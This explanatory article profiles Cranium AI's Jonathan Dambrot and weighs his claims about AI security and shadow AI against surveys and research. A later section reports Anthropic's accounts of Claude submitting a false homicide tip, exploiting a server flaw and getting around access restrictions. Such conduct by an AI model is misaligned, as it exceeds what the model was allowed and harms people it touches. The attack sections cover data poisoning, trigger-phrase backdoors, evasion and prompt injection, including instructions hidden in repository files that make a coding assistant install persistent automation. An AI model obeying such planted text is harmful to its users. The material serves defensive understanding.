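# Jonathan Dambrot on attacks against AI systems and the security of AI in companies

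## Who Jonathan Dambrot is and what he means by AI security

Jonathan Dambrot is the chief executive and co-founder of Cranium AI, a company in the New York area that sells software for securing AI systems. He previously worked in third-party risk, the part of corporate security that deals with suppliers, and was a partner at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which developed Cranium in-house and made it a separate company in 2023. Since then he has argued in interviews and company statements that AI systems in use face attacks that ordinary computer security does not cover, and that the people responsible for a company's security often do not know what AI it runs. He therefore says companies should find their AI systems, test them and keep watching them.

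### Some terms

Most of the systems Dambrot talks about use machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm runs the examples through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, those numbers normally stay fixed, and the model responds to each new input with a prediction, a score or a piece of text. An attacker can tamper with the training examples or with the inputs the model receives in use.

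An AI pipeline is the path from raw data to the user. In Infinum's interview *Navigating AI security and governance in 2024 with Jonathan Dambrot*, recorded live on 24 June 2024, Dambrot named its parts as the data, the toolkits (the software developers use to build and run a model), the model, and the endpoint, where users or other programs reach the model. Few companies own every part. Many rent a model from a supplier and see only its inputs and outputs.

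An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. KPMG's *AI governance for the agentic AI era* (2025) describes such systems as able to perceive, reason, plan and act with little human intervention. Someone who manipulates an agent that can pay invoices may therefore cause it to make a payment, whereas a manipulated chatbot gives a bad answer.

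Two more terms come from corporate security. Third-party risk is the danger a company takes on through its suppliers, such as a payroll contractor losing employees' personal records. Security posture is how well an organisation knows its systems and their weaknesses, and how ready it is to prevent, detect and handle attacks.

### From suppliers' risks to AI

Dambrot counts Cranium as his fourth company. He started the first in high school, making and selling magic tricks, and it paid for college. Prevalent, which he founded while studying for an MBA, assessed the risks that suppliers pose to their customers. According to Shared Assessments' short biography, *Jonathan Dambrot*, he sold it to the investment firm Insight Venture Partners in late 2016. He left in early 2019 and was raising money for another business when KPMG asked him to run its third-party security practice. He told Brett in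 *AI Security*, an autumn 2023 interview for a podcast about founders, that he turned the firm down at first. He then joined as a partner and led the practice worldwide.

At KPMG, Dambrot's team built 16 machine-learning models to help assess suppliers. He told Infinum that one client had tens of thousands of suppliers and could do about 500 assessments a year by hand, while the team could do 50,000 a day with the models. Assessing 20,000 suppliers would therefore take forty years by hand and less than half a day with the models. The figures are his own recollection, and he does not name the client or say how often the automated assessments agreed with what a human assessor would have found.

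Dambrot also says that the models took in sensitive data from some of the largest companies in the world, and that clients used the output to make large decisions about their supply chains. He says he began asking colleagues "when are we going to secure this stuff?" and they did not understand the question. He concluded that nobody had planned for security. He wrote a business plan and a pitch deck over a weekend (he calls the deck possibly the worst ever made), and KPMG gave him an initial $3 million on the understanding that he would build something the firm could spin out.

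He told Brett that he worked on the project for a couple of years before it left KPMG, which puts the idea in about 2021. SiliconANGLE's *Cranium secures $25M in funding to enhance AI security and trust* (2023) dates the company's founding to 2022, inside KPMG Studio, the firm's incubator. The two dates are consistent if the idea came before the formal project.

Accounts differ slightly on who first saw the need for Cranium. In KPMG's press release on the spin-out, *Innovation leader in delivering trust and security to AI models* (2023), KPMG executive Cliff Justice credits the Studio team with identifying the market. Dambrot says he pitched the firm himself and did not yet know that the Studio existed. His own account has changed little over the years. In getAbstract's *AI Governance in the Agentic Era* (2025), a third-party summary of an August 2025 KPMG video, he recalls that large organisations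 rushed AI into service and skipped the security checks that software teams had spent twenty years building into their work. However, he is the only source for the story of the unsecured models. KPMG's release confirms the incubation and the funding but does not mention the models.

Cranium became a separate company in March 2023, and KPMG announced it on 5 April as the first business to leave the Studio. KPMG and SYN Ventures, which invests in security companies, provided seed money and took minority stakes. On 26 October 2023, Cranium announced another $25 million in funding. Telstra Ventures led the round and both earlier investors took part, bringing the total to $32 million, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Security Firm Cranium Raises $25 Million*.

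In May 2026 Cranium announced that it had bought Aiceberg, a company that works on the security of AI agents. Aiceberg's chief executive, Alex Schlager, became Cranium's chief technology officer, and the rest of the staff also joined Cranium. The purchase followed a change in what customers were running. Cranium's 2023 announcements are about models and pipelines, while the 2026 one is largely about agents. In the 2026 announcement, Dambrot promotes the combined product as the "foundational trust layer" that every enterprise needs.

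### What he counts as AI security

When Brett asked him in 2023 what to call his market, Dambrot answered "AI security" and admitted that the phrase confuses people, because many take it to mean using AI to defend computers. He means "securing the AI itself". For example, if a company uses a machine learning program to spot intruders on its network, AI security in his sense includes protecting the program from someone who wants to stop it from detecting them, but not using the program to spot intruders.

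In KPMG's release of April 2023, Dambrot gave a reason for treating AI security as a field of its own. He said that models learn from new inputs, which "creates a unique set of attack methods" that call for new security techniques. The wording is loose, since most models stop learning once training ends and then only respond to what users send them. His point still holds, though, because a model's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. An attacker can therefore change what the system does without touching the code, and a security team that inspects only the code will miss it. In 2024 Dambrot described the new threats as coming on top of all the standard computer security problems that AI systems share with other software.

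He divided the work into four areas in the 2023 interview. The first is discovery, which means finding out where an organisation uses AI and what risks follow from that use. He says he starts there because he had asked roughly 100 chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives responsible for an organisation's security) how to find this out and had not received a satisfactory answer.

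The next step is monitoring for attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting a model's training data. Dambrot found that many organisations did not even have words for these attacks, so he expects them to start this monitoring as they mature, after they have learned which AI systems they run.

Compliance, the third area, means showing that an AI system meets the rules that apply to it, which a company may have to do for a regulator, a customer or its own managers. Dambrot mainly had in mind the European Union's AI Act and the AI risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Cranium sells a product called AI Card that automates part of this work. By 2024 he was pointing to the size of the fines, up to 7 per cent of turnover under the AI Act compared with 4 per cent under Europe's earlier privacy law.

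The fourth area is suppliers' AI. Some companies have no data scientists and build no models, yet depend on AI services that others run. Dambrot told Brett that Cranium took the technology it had built for companies' own AI systems and applied it to their suppliers' systems. In a release on a partnership between Cranium and Supply Wisdom, a firm that monitors supply chains, he also said that a company is "exposed" if it does not know where its suppliers' models come from or how they are behaving. This extends his work on supplier risk at Prevalent to include AI models.

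Dambrot listed the four areas in reply to a question about what Cranium does, so the list describes the company's products as well as the field. None of the four covers the ethics of a given use of AI or explainability, the effort to show why a model gave the answer it did, though compliance touches both where a law requires it. In 2024 he spoke approvingly of companies that had set up governance committees with members from legal, privacy, compliance and security teams, and such committees would be the place for ethical questions. The advice he and his KPMG co-presenter gave in 2025 does not depend on explainability. getAbstract reports that they stressed how hard it is to understand and audit AI agents, and recommended building security in from the start and testing continuously.

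The definition is not entirely clear-cut, because Dambrot told Infinum that some weaknesses of AI systems do not involve a hacker and that a team testing a system should look for those too. One of his examples was Air Canada's chatbot, which the company had connected to customers without a check. The chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour.

### His outlook and his interest

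Dambrot is optimistic about AI. In 2024 he called himself "a bit of a utopian" and said that people would be better off in fifty years than they are now, just as most people are better off now than they would have been fifty years ago. He thinks the world needs tools like AI to solve its major problems. He told Brett that he had "never seen more fear around any type of technology than AI", and he traces some of that fear to films in which the robots always kill everyone. He thinks companies can manage the risks of the AI they use today, but that some of what people fear could happen if companies fail to do so.

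Dambrot sees too much trust as well as fear. He likes to talk about drivers who followed their navigation systems into lakes, and about an experiment in which people followed a robot past the exit signs in a simulated fire, even though it had earlier led them to the wrong room. He says people claim to distrust machines but then follow their instructions. Companies make the same mistake when they put a model's output directly into their products.

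Despite the risks, Dambrot does not advise companies to put off adopting AI. In autumn 2023 he predicted that some business models would fail within three to five years, or by late 2026 to late 2028, because their owners had adopted AI too late. He named no industry or company by which to judge the forecast. In support he said that the share of businesses using AI had risen from about 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent in six months, but he gave no source. By June 2024 he was also warning that adopting AI with a design that leaves a company open to attack is "almost just as bad as getting left behind". He is wary of regulation too. Asked whether regulators might kill innovation, he said "absolutely". He worried mostly about uneven rules, with strict ones in Europe, a different set in each American state and none in countries such as India, so that companies would build wherever the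 rules were loosest.

Dambrot recommends the kind of product that he sells through Cranium. Cranium's sales sheet, *Full Visibility and Control for Enterprise AI* (2026), opens with the problem he describes in interviews, that most organisations cannot see all the AI in their environments, and then offers a product that finds it. The hosts of his interviews often have a stake as well. KPMG owns part of Cranium and sells consulting services alongside its software, and Infinum, a design agency, helped design the product.

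This does not make him wrong, but it affects how far his statements can be relied on without other evidence. He ran models on sensitive client data before most security teams had thought about it, and people who have seen a problem first-hand often start companies to solve it. He can speak from experience about his own practice, but his claims about companies in general, especially those with numbers, need support from people who do not gain if they are true. For instance, Infinum's survey of digital leaders found that 73 per cent felt unprepared to bring AI tools into their operations. Dambrot's own estimate, in Infinum's *AI Security and Governance*, was closer to 90 per cent, and the only basis offered for the higher figure is his experience. Evidence that a danger exists also does not show that buying a platform reduces it.

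## The attacks he warns about

In a 2023 interview with Brett, Dambrot named backdoors, data poisoning, model poisoning and model evasion as attacks specific to AI. In a 2024 interview with Infinum, he named poisoning and backdoors. He did not mention model theft or prompt injection in either interview. Cranium warned publicly about a form of prompt injection in February 2026, but it quoted Daniel Carroll, its chief technology officer at the time, rather than Dambrot.

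Two outside catalogues can be used to check the list. NIST published the first, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker strikes, the access and knowledge the attacker needs, and the resulting harm. It lists four kinds of harm. A system may give the wrong output the attacker wants, stop being usable, or leak private information, and a model that generates text or images may also produce material its owner has tried to block.

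The second catalogue is ATLAS, a public list of methods for attacking AI systems. It is kept by MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for each method. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an authorised test or on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. ATLAS is not completely independent of Dambrot's company, Cranium. He told Infinum that Josh Harguess, Cranium's head of AI security in 2024, had come from MITRE with several colleagues. But many others contribute to ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen organisations, among them Microsoft, Siemens and JPMorganChase, but not Cranium.

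### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs to control some of that data but not the model. Suppose a company trains an email filter on messages its staff have marked as spam or harmless. An attacker who gets enough spam marked as harmless can teach the filter to let it through. Poisoning can also make a model worse overall, or wrong only on a few inputs the attacker chooses.

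Dambrot listed model poisoning separately, as do Vassilev and colleagues. In this attack, the attacker changes the model itself, for example by offering companies a ready-made model that already contains the unwanted behaviour. This is a supplier risk of the kind Dambrot worked on for years.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult outside the laboratory because few attackers can influence training, but they list three real cases. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and the service then misclassified that family.

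All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. Dambrot said in April 2023 that models learn from new inputs, which is true of these systems but not of all AI. A company whose model stopped learning before release is safe from this version of the attack, though someone may have poisoned the training data earlier.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The attacker usually plants it during training, by poisoning the data or tampering with the model. A backdoored model might, for example, approve a fraudulent document or answer a dangerous request that it would normally refuse.

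Dambrot told Infinum that these backdoors can differ from traditional software backdoors. A traditional backdoor, such as a secret password, is code that a reviewer can find and read. In a model, the behaviour is spread across millions or billions of numbers, and the model passes ordinary tests unless someone happens to use the trigger.

The largest experiment on planting backdoors, from October 2025, was a collaboration between Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text or only a fixed number of documents. Earlier researchers had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model in the experiment, 0.1 per cent would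 have been about 155,000 documents of the length the team used.

The team trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

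At every model size, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work and 250 were enough. The team measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the trigger raised the score by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, or about one token in 620,000.

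Gibberish is only a nuisance, but the team found the same pattern with a more dangerous behaviour. They further trained a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on examples in which it obeyed harmful requests if the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. This attack would be harder to arrange because companies do not normally gather examples for this kind of training from the open web, although they often buy them from outside contractors.

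Thirteen billion parameters is small for a modern language model, and Anthropic wrote that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The team did not take the models poisoned in their first round of training through the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, so they do not know whether the backdoors would survive it. In a side experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

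Anthropic also pointed out that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen page into the training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. Getting a page in may not be so hard, though, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. The experiment supports Dambrot's view that companies should take poisoning and backdoors seriously, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a model that companies use.

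### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Dambrot calls this kind of attack "model evasion". It takes place while the model is in use and doesn't change the model. An attacker with a full copy of the model can calculate which small changes to an input will cause an error. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has to experiment, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. Attackers can also develop the altered input on their own model before using it on the target, because different models often make the same mistakes.

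These attacks do harm by making an AI system reach a wrong decision. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs to make a vision system misread them, and have printed spectacle frames that make a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. In Dambrot's field, the obvious targets are programs that detect malicious software or intruders. Researchers have fooled several such commercial products, including Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection.

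Criminals use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in order to claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks or showed the camera deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system in a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about, and found 100 whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images to evade it, without any calculation.

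These are real attacks on AI systems, so Dambrot is right to list evasion. But a good wig might fool a human clerk too, and a company that prepared only for the mathematical attacks in research papers would have missed most of what criminals did. Neither kind is easy to stop. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that defeated thirteen published defences. Training a model on correctly labelled adversarial inputs, which they consider among the most promising defences, usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs.

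### Model theft

Model theft means copying a trained model, either by stealing its files or by training an imitation on its answers. Stealing the files requires a break-in or a dishonest insider, but making an imitation may require only a customer's account. The owner loses income because the thief no longer has to pay to use the model, according to the ATLAS entry republished by PromptRiskDB. The thief can also study the copy to prepare adversarial inputs for the original. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* describes how answers to queries can also reveal private information about the training data.

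Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that nobody can recover an exact copy of a model from its answers, and that even building a model that behaves identically can take an impractical amount of computing. But a thief usually needs only an imitation that is nearly as good at the profitable tasks.

The main evidence from 2026 is an incident rather than an experiment. According to an entry dated 23 February 2026 in the ATLAS data on PromptRiskDB, Anthropic uncovered campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to extract the abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. The accusation comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three.

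If the account is right, large-scale imitation is happening to a company that develops and sells a leading model. Most of the companies Dambrot addresses rent such models, so the supplier would bear the loss. The risk is greater for a company that has trained a model on its own private data, as Dambrot's team at KPMG had.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and needs no access to the system. Both forms take place while the model is in use.

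Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell whether a sentence in an email is an order or just text to summarise. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a user as if it were a command. Prompt injection can cause all four of the harms in their taxonomy. For example, an assistant that reads a user's email might find a message with instructions to forward other messages to a stranger, and do so.

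In 2024, Dambrot told Infinum that the threats to a system depend on its architecture. He gave the example of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can edit one of those documents can use it for prompt injection, though Dambrot did not name this attack.

Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model runs an agent, because the injected text can then lead to actions. In June 2025, researchers at Zenity, an agent security company, used prompt injection to extract an organisation's data through a customer service agent. They had built the agent themselves with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, so the ATLAS data on PromptRiskDB lists the case as an exercise. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without continuous human oversight, and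 identified the steps attackers depend on. The map helps defenders decide where to intervene, but it does not measure how often attacks happen.

On 4 February 2026, Cranium AI warned of an attack through AI coding assistants, which read and write software for programmers. Programmers often start from a repository, a shared folder of code that someone else has published. Cranium AI said that an attacker could hide instructions in one of a repository's routine text files. An assistant that read the file might then quietly install automation files on the programmer's computer. Those files could run the attacker's code, steal data or spread the attack to other repositories, and they would remain after the programmer restarted the assistant.

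Carroll called the discovery "a pivotal moment in AI security" because it turns an agent's autonomy against its user. That is strong language for an attack that was already partly known. Vassilev and colleagues had described injected instructions that spread from one email user to the next, and Cranium itself said, without giving names, that others in the industry had confirmed this class of exploit. Cranium's main addition is an attack that persists, whereas many attacks on language models end with the conversation. The company rated the severity "high-to-critical" but named no affected product and reported no victim, so its warning is best read as a laboratory demonstration.

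Cranium also warned that asking a human to approve each of the assistant's actions is often not enough, because people tire of approving things and pay less attention, especially when the code is outside their expertise. This is plausible, and it fits Dambrot's complaint that people trust machines more than they admit.

### Are the threats new?

Dambrot told Infinum that the threats are "unique". Vassilev and colleagues agree that attacks on a model's data and statistics differ from ordinary computer attacks, and that AI systems face both. But many of the attacks are not recent. The taxonomy traces evasion to a 1988 theoretical paper and 2004 work on spam filters, and poisoning to 2006 attacks on security software. Researchers had studied evasion and poisoning for more than a decade before Dambrot asked his colleagues at KPMG about security.

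More companies are now exposed, and their AI systems can do more. ATLAS has grown quickly as a result. In September 2025 it held 112 entries, made up of 66 techniques and 46 variants of them. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the total at about 170 in the May 2026 release. Some of this growth came from MITRE and its partners setting out to add attacks on agents and moving to monthly updates, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the danger.

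In June 2024 Dambrot predicted that AI threats would become as familiar as phishing and ransomware within a year or two. The list of contributors to ATLAS suggests that some large banks and manufacturers have reached that point. The list doesn't show whether smaller companies have, because they rarely have staff who could contribute.

The lack of dependable defences is a better reason to worry about these attacks than their novelty. Modern cryptographic methods often have mathematical proofs that they are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, and that most defences are used because they seem to work. A new attack can therefore defeat them.

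### When nobody attacks

Some of Dambrot's stories about misplaced trust in AI involve no obvious attacker, and he does not claim that all of them are attacks. They still matter because a company that buys protection against attackers may remain exposed to ordinary mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures such as inaccuracy from their taxonomy unless an adversary is involved.

Dambrot calls the refund policy from Air Canada's chatbot "completely hallucinated". By his account, the model produced the false statement by itself and the customer did not trick it, so the case is a product failure that led to legal costs.

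The story of the robot in the simulated fire is further from an attack on AI. Dambrot takes it from a book by a man who helps run Microsoft's AI red team, which tries to break the company's own systems. As he tells it, the scientist in charge made the robot lose its way on purpose to test the people, not to defeat its software. Dambrot says people followed the robot "to their death", which cannot be literally true.

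The car dealer's case is hard to classify as an attack or a malfunction. Dambrot says that a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot "basically sold a car for a dollar", but he doesn't say whether the customer got the car or what the customer typed. If the customer deliberately talked the chatbot into the price, this was direct prompt injection and the customer was the attacker, even if it was meant as a joke. If the chatbot came up with the price by itself, it was a malfunction like Air Canada's. The dealer could have prevented either one by requiring a check before the chatbot agreed to a price.

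## His claim that security teams cannot see the AI in use

Dambrot tells companies to start by finding their AI, which is useful advice only if they do not already know where it is. His reasons for thinking so are scattered over several interviews. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. AI enters a company faster than anyone records it.
2. Security staff and the data scientists who build AI systems seldom talk to each other.
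3. Nobody can protect a system they do not know about.
4. Companies should therefore find their AI before they do anything else to secure it.

Dambrot bases his claim of a gap between security staff and data scientists mainly on experience, including with KPMG colleagues who did not understand his question about securing models. He told Infinum in 2024 that checking an AI system takes people who understand security, people who understand AI, and tools to connect the two. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) describes a similar gap around Salesforce, the customer database many companies use. Varonis, which sells data security software, writes that administrators usually handle the database's security settings and the security team is not always told. An AI agent added to the database can then reach whatever the administrators left open.

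### The conversations with CISOs

In autumn 2023, Dambrot told Brett that he had spoken with about 100 CISOs over perhaps two years and that none of them could tell him how to find the AI in their organisations. He did not blame them, saying they were rightly busy with the threats that were already hurting their companies.

Dambrot did not pick the CISOs at random. If he had picked 100 at random and none had an answer, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all CISOs had one, because if the share were 3 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent. He was also developing a product to solve the problem he asked about, and he alone judged which answers were good enough. Much of the period fell before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few CISOs had much reason to think about the question.

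The conversations are decent evidence that no well-known method existed by 2023, and the lack of one is a good reason to start a company. They cannot show what share of companies lacked a list of their AI, and they are too old to be evidence about companies in 2026.

In May 2024 he went further, saying "No one knows if their AI is secure" in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Cranium launches exposure management solution to safeguard AI systems* (2024). This is a different claim, because a CISO could have a complete list of AI systems and still not know whether they are secure. Taken literally, it would also cover companies that had already tested their systems. He made the claim while launching a product that he said would give customers "peace of mind".

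Cranium's 2026 sales sheet contains the more careful claim that most organisations cannot see all of their AI. This is probably true, but a company that overlooks even one chatbot account would count among them.

### Three things called shadow AI

Shadow AI is AI that people in an organisation use without the security team's approval or knowledge. The term covers three different situations.

The most familiar example is an employee pasting a contract into a public chatbot. This can continue even after a company approves a chatbot, because people can keep using their own accounts, where the company cannot see what they type. According to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), one-third of employees use AI tools through personal accounts. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, estimates that nearly half of all workplace interactions with AI go through such accounts.

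Teams can also build shadow AI themselves, such as when data scientists train a model or a programmer connects a rented model to the company's files, and nobody tells the security team. This is closest to what Dambrot saw at KPMG, where his own team was building the models.

Finally, a supplier may add AI to software that the company has already bought. The company approved the software, perhaps years earlier, but has not reviewed the new feature. *11 Stats About Shadow AI in 2026* (Blanton, 2026) gives a forecast that 70 per cent of employees' interactions with AI would go through such features by 2026, but names no source. Dambrot told Infinum that AI from outside suppliers is often "more of a black box", so a company that knows about the feature may still not know how the supplier trained the model.

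Suppose a firm has 400 uses of AI and its official register lists 120 of them, or 30 per cent. The security team scans the firm's code and cloud accounts, which raises the known total to 260, or 65 per cent, but the team still doesn't know about the other 140.

The scans would mostly have found systems that the firm's own teams built, because those leave traces such as software packages, stored model files and bills from a model supplier. The missing 140 are probably mostly public chatbots and features in bought software. A chatbot in a browser leaves nothing in the firm's code, and a supplier's feature runs on the supplier's computers. The scans may also have missed a few in-house systems, such as a model that someone runs on a laptop. Scanning the code again would find few of the 140, so the firm would have to check its network traffic and ask its suppliers and staff.

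Four hundred is a plausible number for a firm that has adopted AI eagerly, since Cyberhaven's heaviest adopters use more than 300 generative AI tools. But a real firm would see only 260 of the systems and would not know the total. If it added all 260 to the register, it might believe the register was complete.

The number of AI uses that security teams cannot see is also a poor measure of the danger. One unregistered agent that can pay invoices could be more dangerous than a hundred people asking a chatbot to improve their emails. Akamai attributes a disproportionate share of the risk to the most active 5 per cent of users, who hold long sessions and routinely share files.

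### What the surveys measured

The most useful evidence that companies use more AI than they have on record compares AI with other software. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports data from the platform of Reco, which sells security for cloud software. Organisations had authorised 79 per cent of all their cloud applications, but 80 per cent of their AI tools were "ungoverned". "Ungoverned" may not mean exactly "unauthorised", and the AI count includes browser extensions, which companies often ignore whether or not they contain AI. Still, the difference is large, and it comes from records of use rather than managers' memories.

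JumpCloud, which sells software for managing staff accounts and devices, reported in early 2026 that 60 per cent of IT leaders thought AI adoption was outpacing their ability to secure it. MacTech's *Study shows widening gap between AI maturity and AI readiness* (2026) adds that this share had not changed for three years. That suggests a lasting problem, though IT leaders are no more likely to notice it than before.

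Estimates of how many employees use unapproved AI vary widely. Particle's *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* reports that the password company 1Password surveyed 5,200 knowledge workers in 2025 and found that 27 per cent had used it. Chan's *Top 50 Shadow AI Statistics 2026* reports that the security company UpGuard put the figure at 81 per cent in the same year, and at 88 per cent among security leaders. The figure for security leaders complicates Dambrot's argument, because those who use unapproved AI themselves know about at least that use.

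The same problem affects a survey by the network security company Cato Networks of 600 IT leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Of these, 61 per cent had found unauthorised AI tools, so they could see at least some of them. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI* reports that only 26 per cent had software to monitor the use of AI, which is better evidence for Dambrot. Almost half either did not track it or dealt with it only when an issue came up.

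Few surveys ask directly about visibility, and their results differ widely. Cybersecurity Insiders and Cyera, a data security company, surveyed 921 security and IT professionals. Analytics Insight's *AI Adoption Surges While Governance Lags* (2025) reports that 83 per cent of organisations use AI in daily work, but only 13 per cent claim strong visibility into how it handles sensitive data. Cyera's *83% Use AI; Only 13% Have Visibility* gives a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, which accounts for chance in a random sample but not for a sponsor's choice of questions or respondents.

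By contrast, Bitdefender's *Your biggest AI risk may be the AI you never approved* mentions research in which more than half of IT and security professionals believed they had "full visibility" into AI use. Bitdefender sells security software and would gain more from the opposite result. Still, Bitdefender's writer doubts the answers and suspects that people define "full visibility" too generously. The firm in the example could give that answer in good faith while missing 140 uses. The questions also differ, since knowing which AI tools people use is easier than knowing what happens to the data inside them.

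The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, cites three other figures in a paper on shadow AI: 98, 86 and 37 per cent. These need more care because each is somewhat misleading at face value.

The paper cites Chan's list, which collects other people's statistics, for the 98 per cent figure. The figure probably comes from Varonis, which examined the systems of 1,000 organisations and found that 98 per cent had employees using unapproved applications, "including shadow AI". An organisation whose only unapproved application was a calendar would count, so the figure does not show that 98 per cent of companies have shadow AI.

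The paper credits the 86 per cent figure to Blanton, whose list does not contain it. The figure comes with no sample or survey question, so it is no use as evidence.

The 37 per cent probably comes from a study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute for IBM. IBM (2025) reported that 63 per cent of the organisations had no policy on governing AI or were still writing one, which leaves 37 per cent with a policy. All 600 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so they may have been worse prepared than most. An organisation can also have a policy without having a list of the AI systems it uses. A less quoted result from the same study is closer to Dambrot's point. Only 34 per cent of the organisations with policies, or about one in eight of all those in the study, regularly checked for unapproved AI.

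Nearly every sponsor named here sells a solution to the problem, and none of the surveys shows conclusively how many companies lack a good list of the AI they use. The surveys do make it likely that most companies don't know about some of the chatbots and other tools their staff use. They are weaker evidence about models that a company's own teams build, and Dambrot's questions to the CISOs were in large part about those models.

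### Knowing a system exists and knowing what it does

A company can know about an AI system and still have little idea what it is doing. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 think up and carry out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

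Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Most of the delay seems to have passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, repeats a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered it only after more than two months.

A better register would not have helped Anthropic, which had built the model and given it the task. The company needed a person or program to check promptly what the model had done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. Most businesses have less expertise than an AI developer for noticing such actions, although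 a developer testing its own model is not a typical business.

The police's experience counts against the claim that nobody can protect against what they do not know about. They did not know that an AI system had written to them. When they looked, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. An ordinary precaution had worked against an AI system that would never have appeared on any list of theirs.

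Companies can take similar precautions. Varonis recommends limiting what each account can reach, so that a thief who steals one can do less damage. These limits also restrict what an unknown AI tool can read through that account. Dambrot is right that a company cannot test or monitor a model it has not found, but it can protect its data in the meantime.

Approved products need the same attention. Varonis found that 90 per cent of organisations had sensitive files open to all employees through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's documents. These companies presumably knew they had Copilot but may not have known which files it could show to whom. Only one company in ten had labelled its files. A company that knows about an AI system may still be unable to stop it quickly. Optro, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, cites a 2026 survey by ISACA, a professional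 body for IT auditors, in which 56 per cent of respondents could not say how quickly they could shut down an AI system in an incident.

This is consistent with Dambrot's wider programme, which puts monitoring after discovery. But it means that a company should not treat a finished list of its AI systems as proof that they are under control.

### His forecasts about regulation

In the 2023 interview with Brett, Dambrot said companies would soon need to know where they used AI, whether it was secure and compliant, and what AI their suppliers depended on. He said those that did not know would have a problem in "months, not years", because of excessive trust in AI and regulations he expected over the following six months. He thought enforcement of the EU's AI Act would begin in about 18 months.

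He spoke of the Act as already approved, but the European Parliament did not adopt the final text until March 2024, and it came into force that August. The text set these dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
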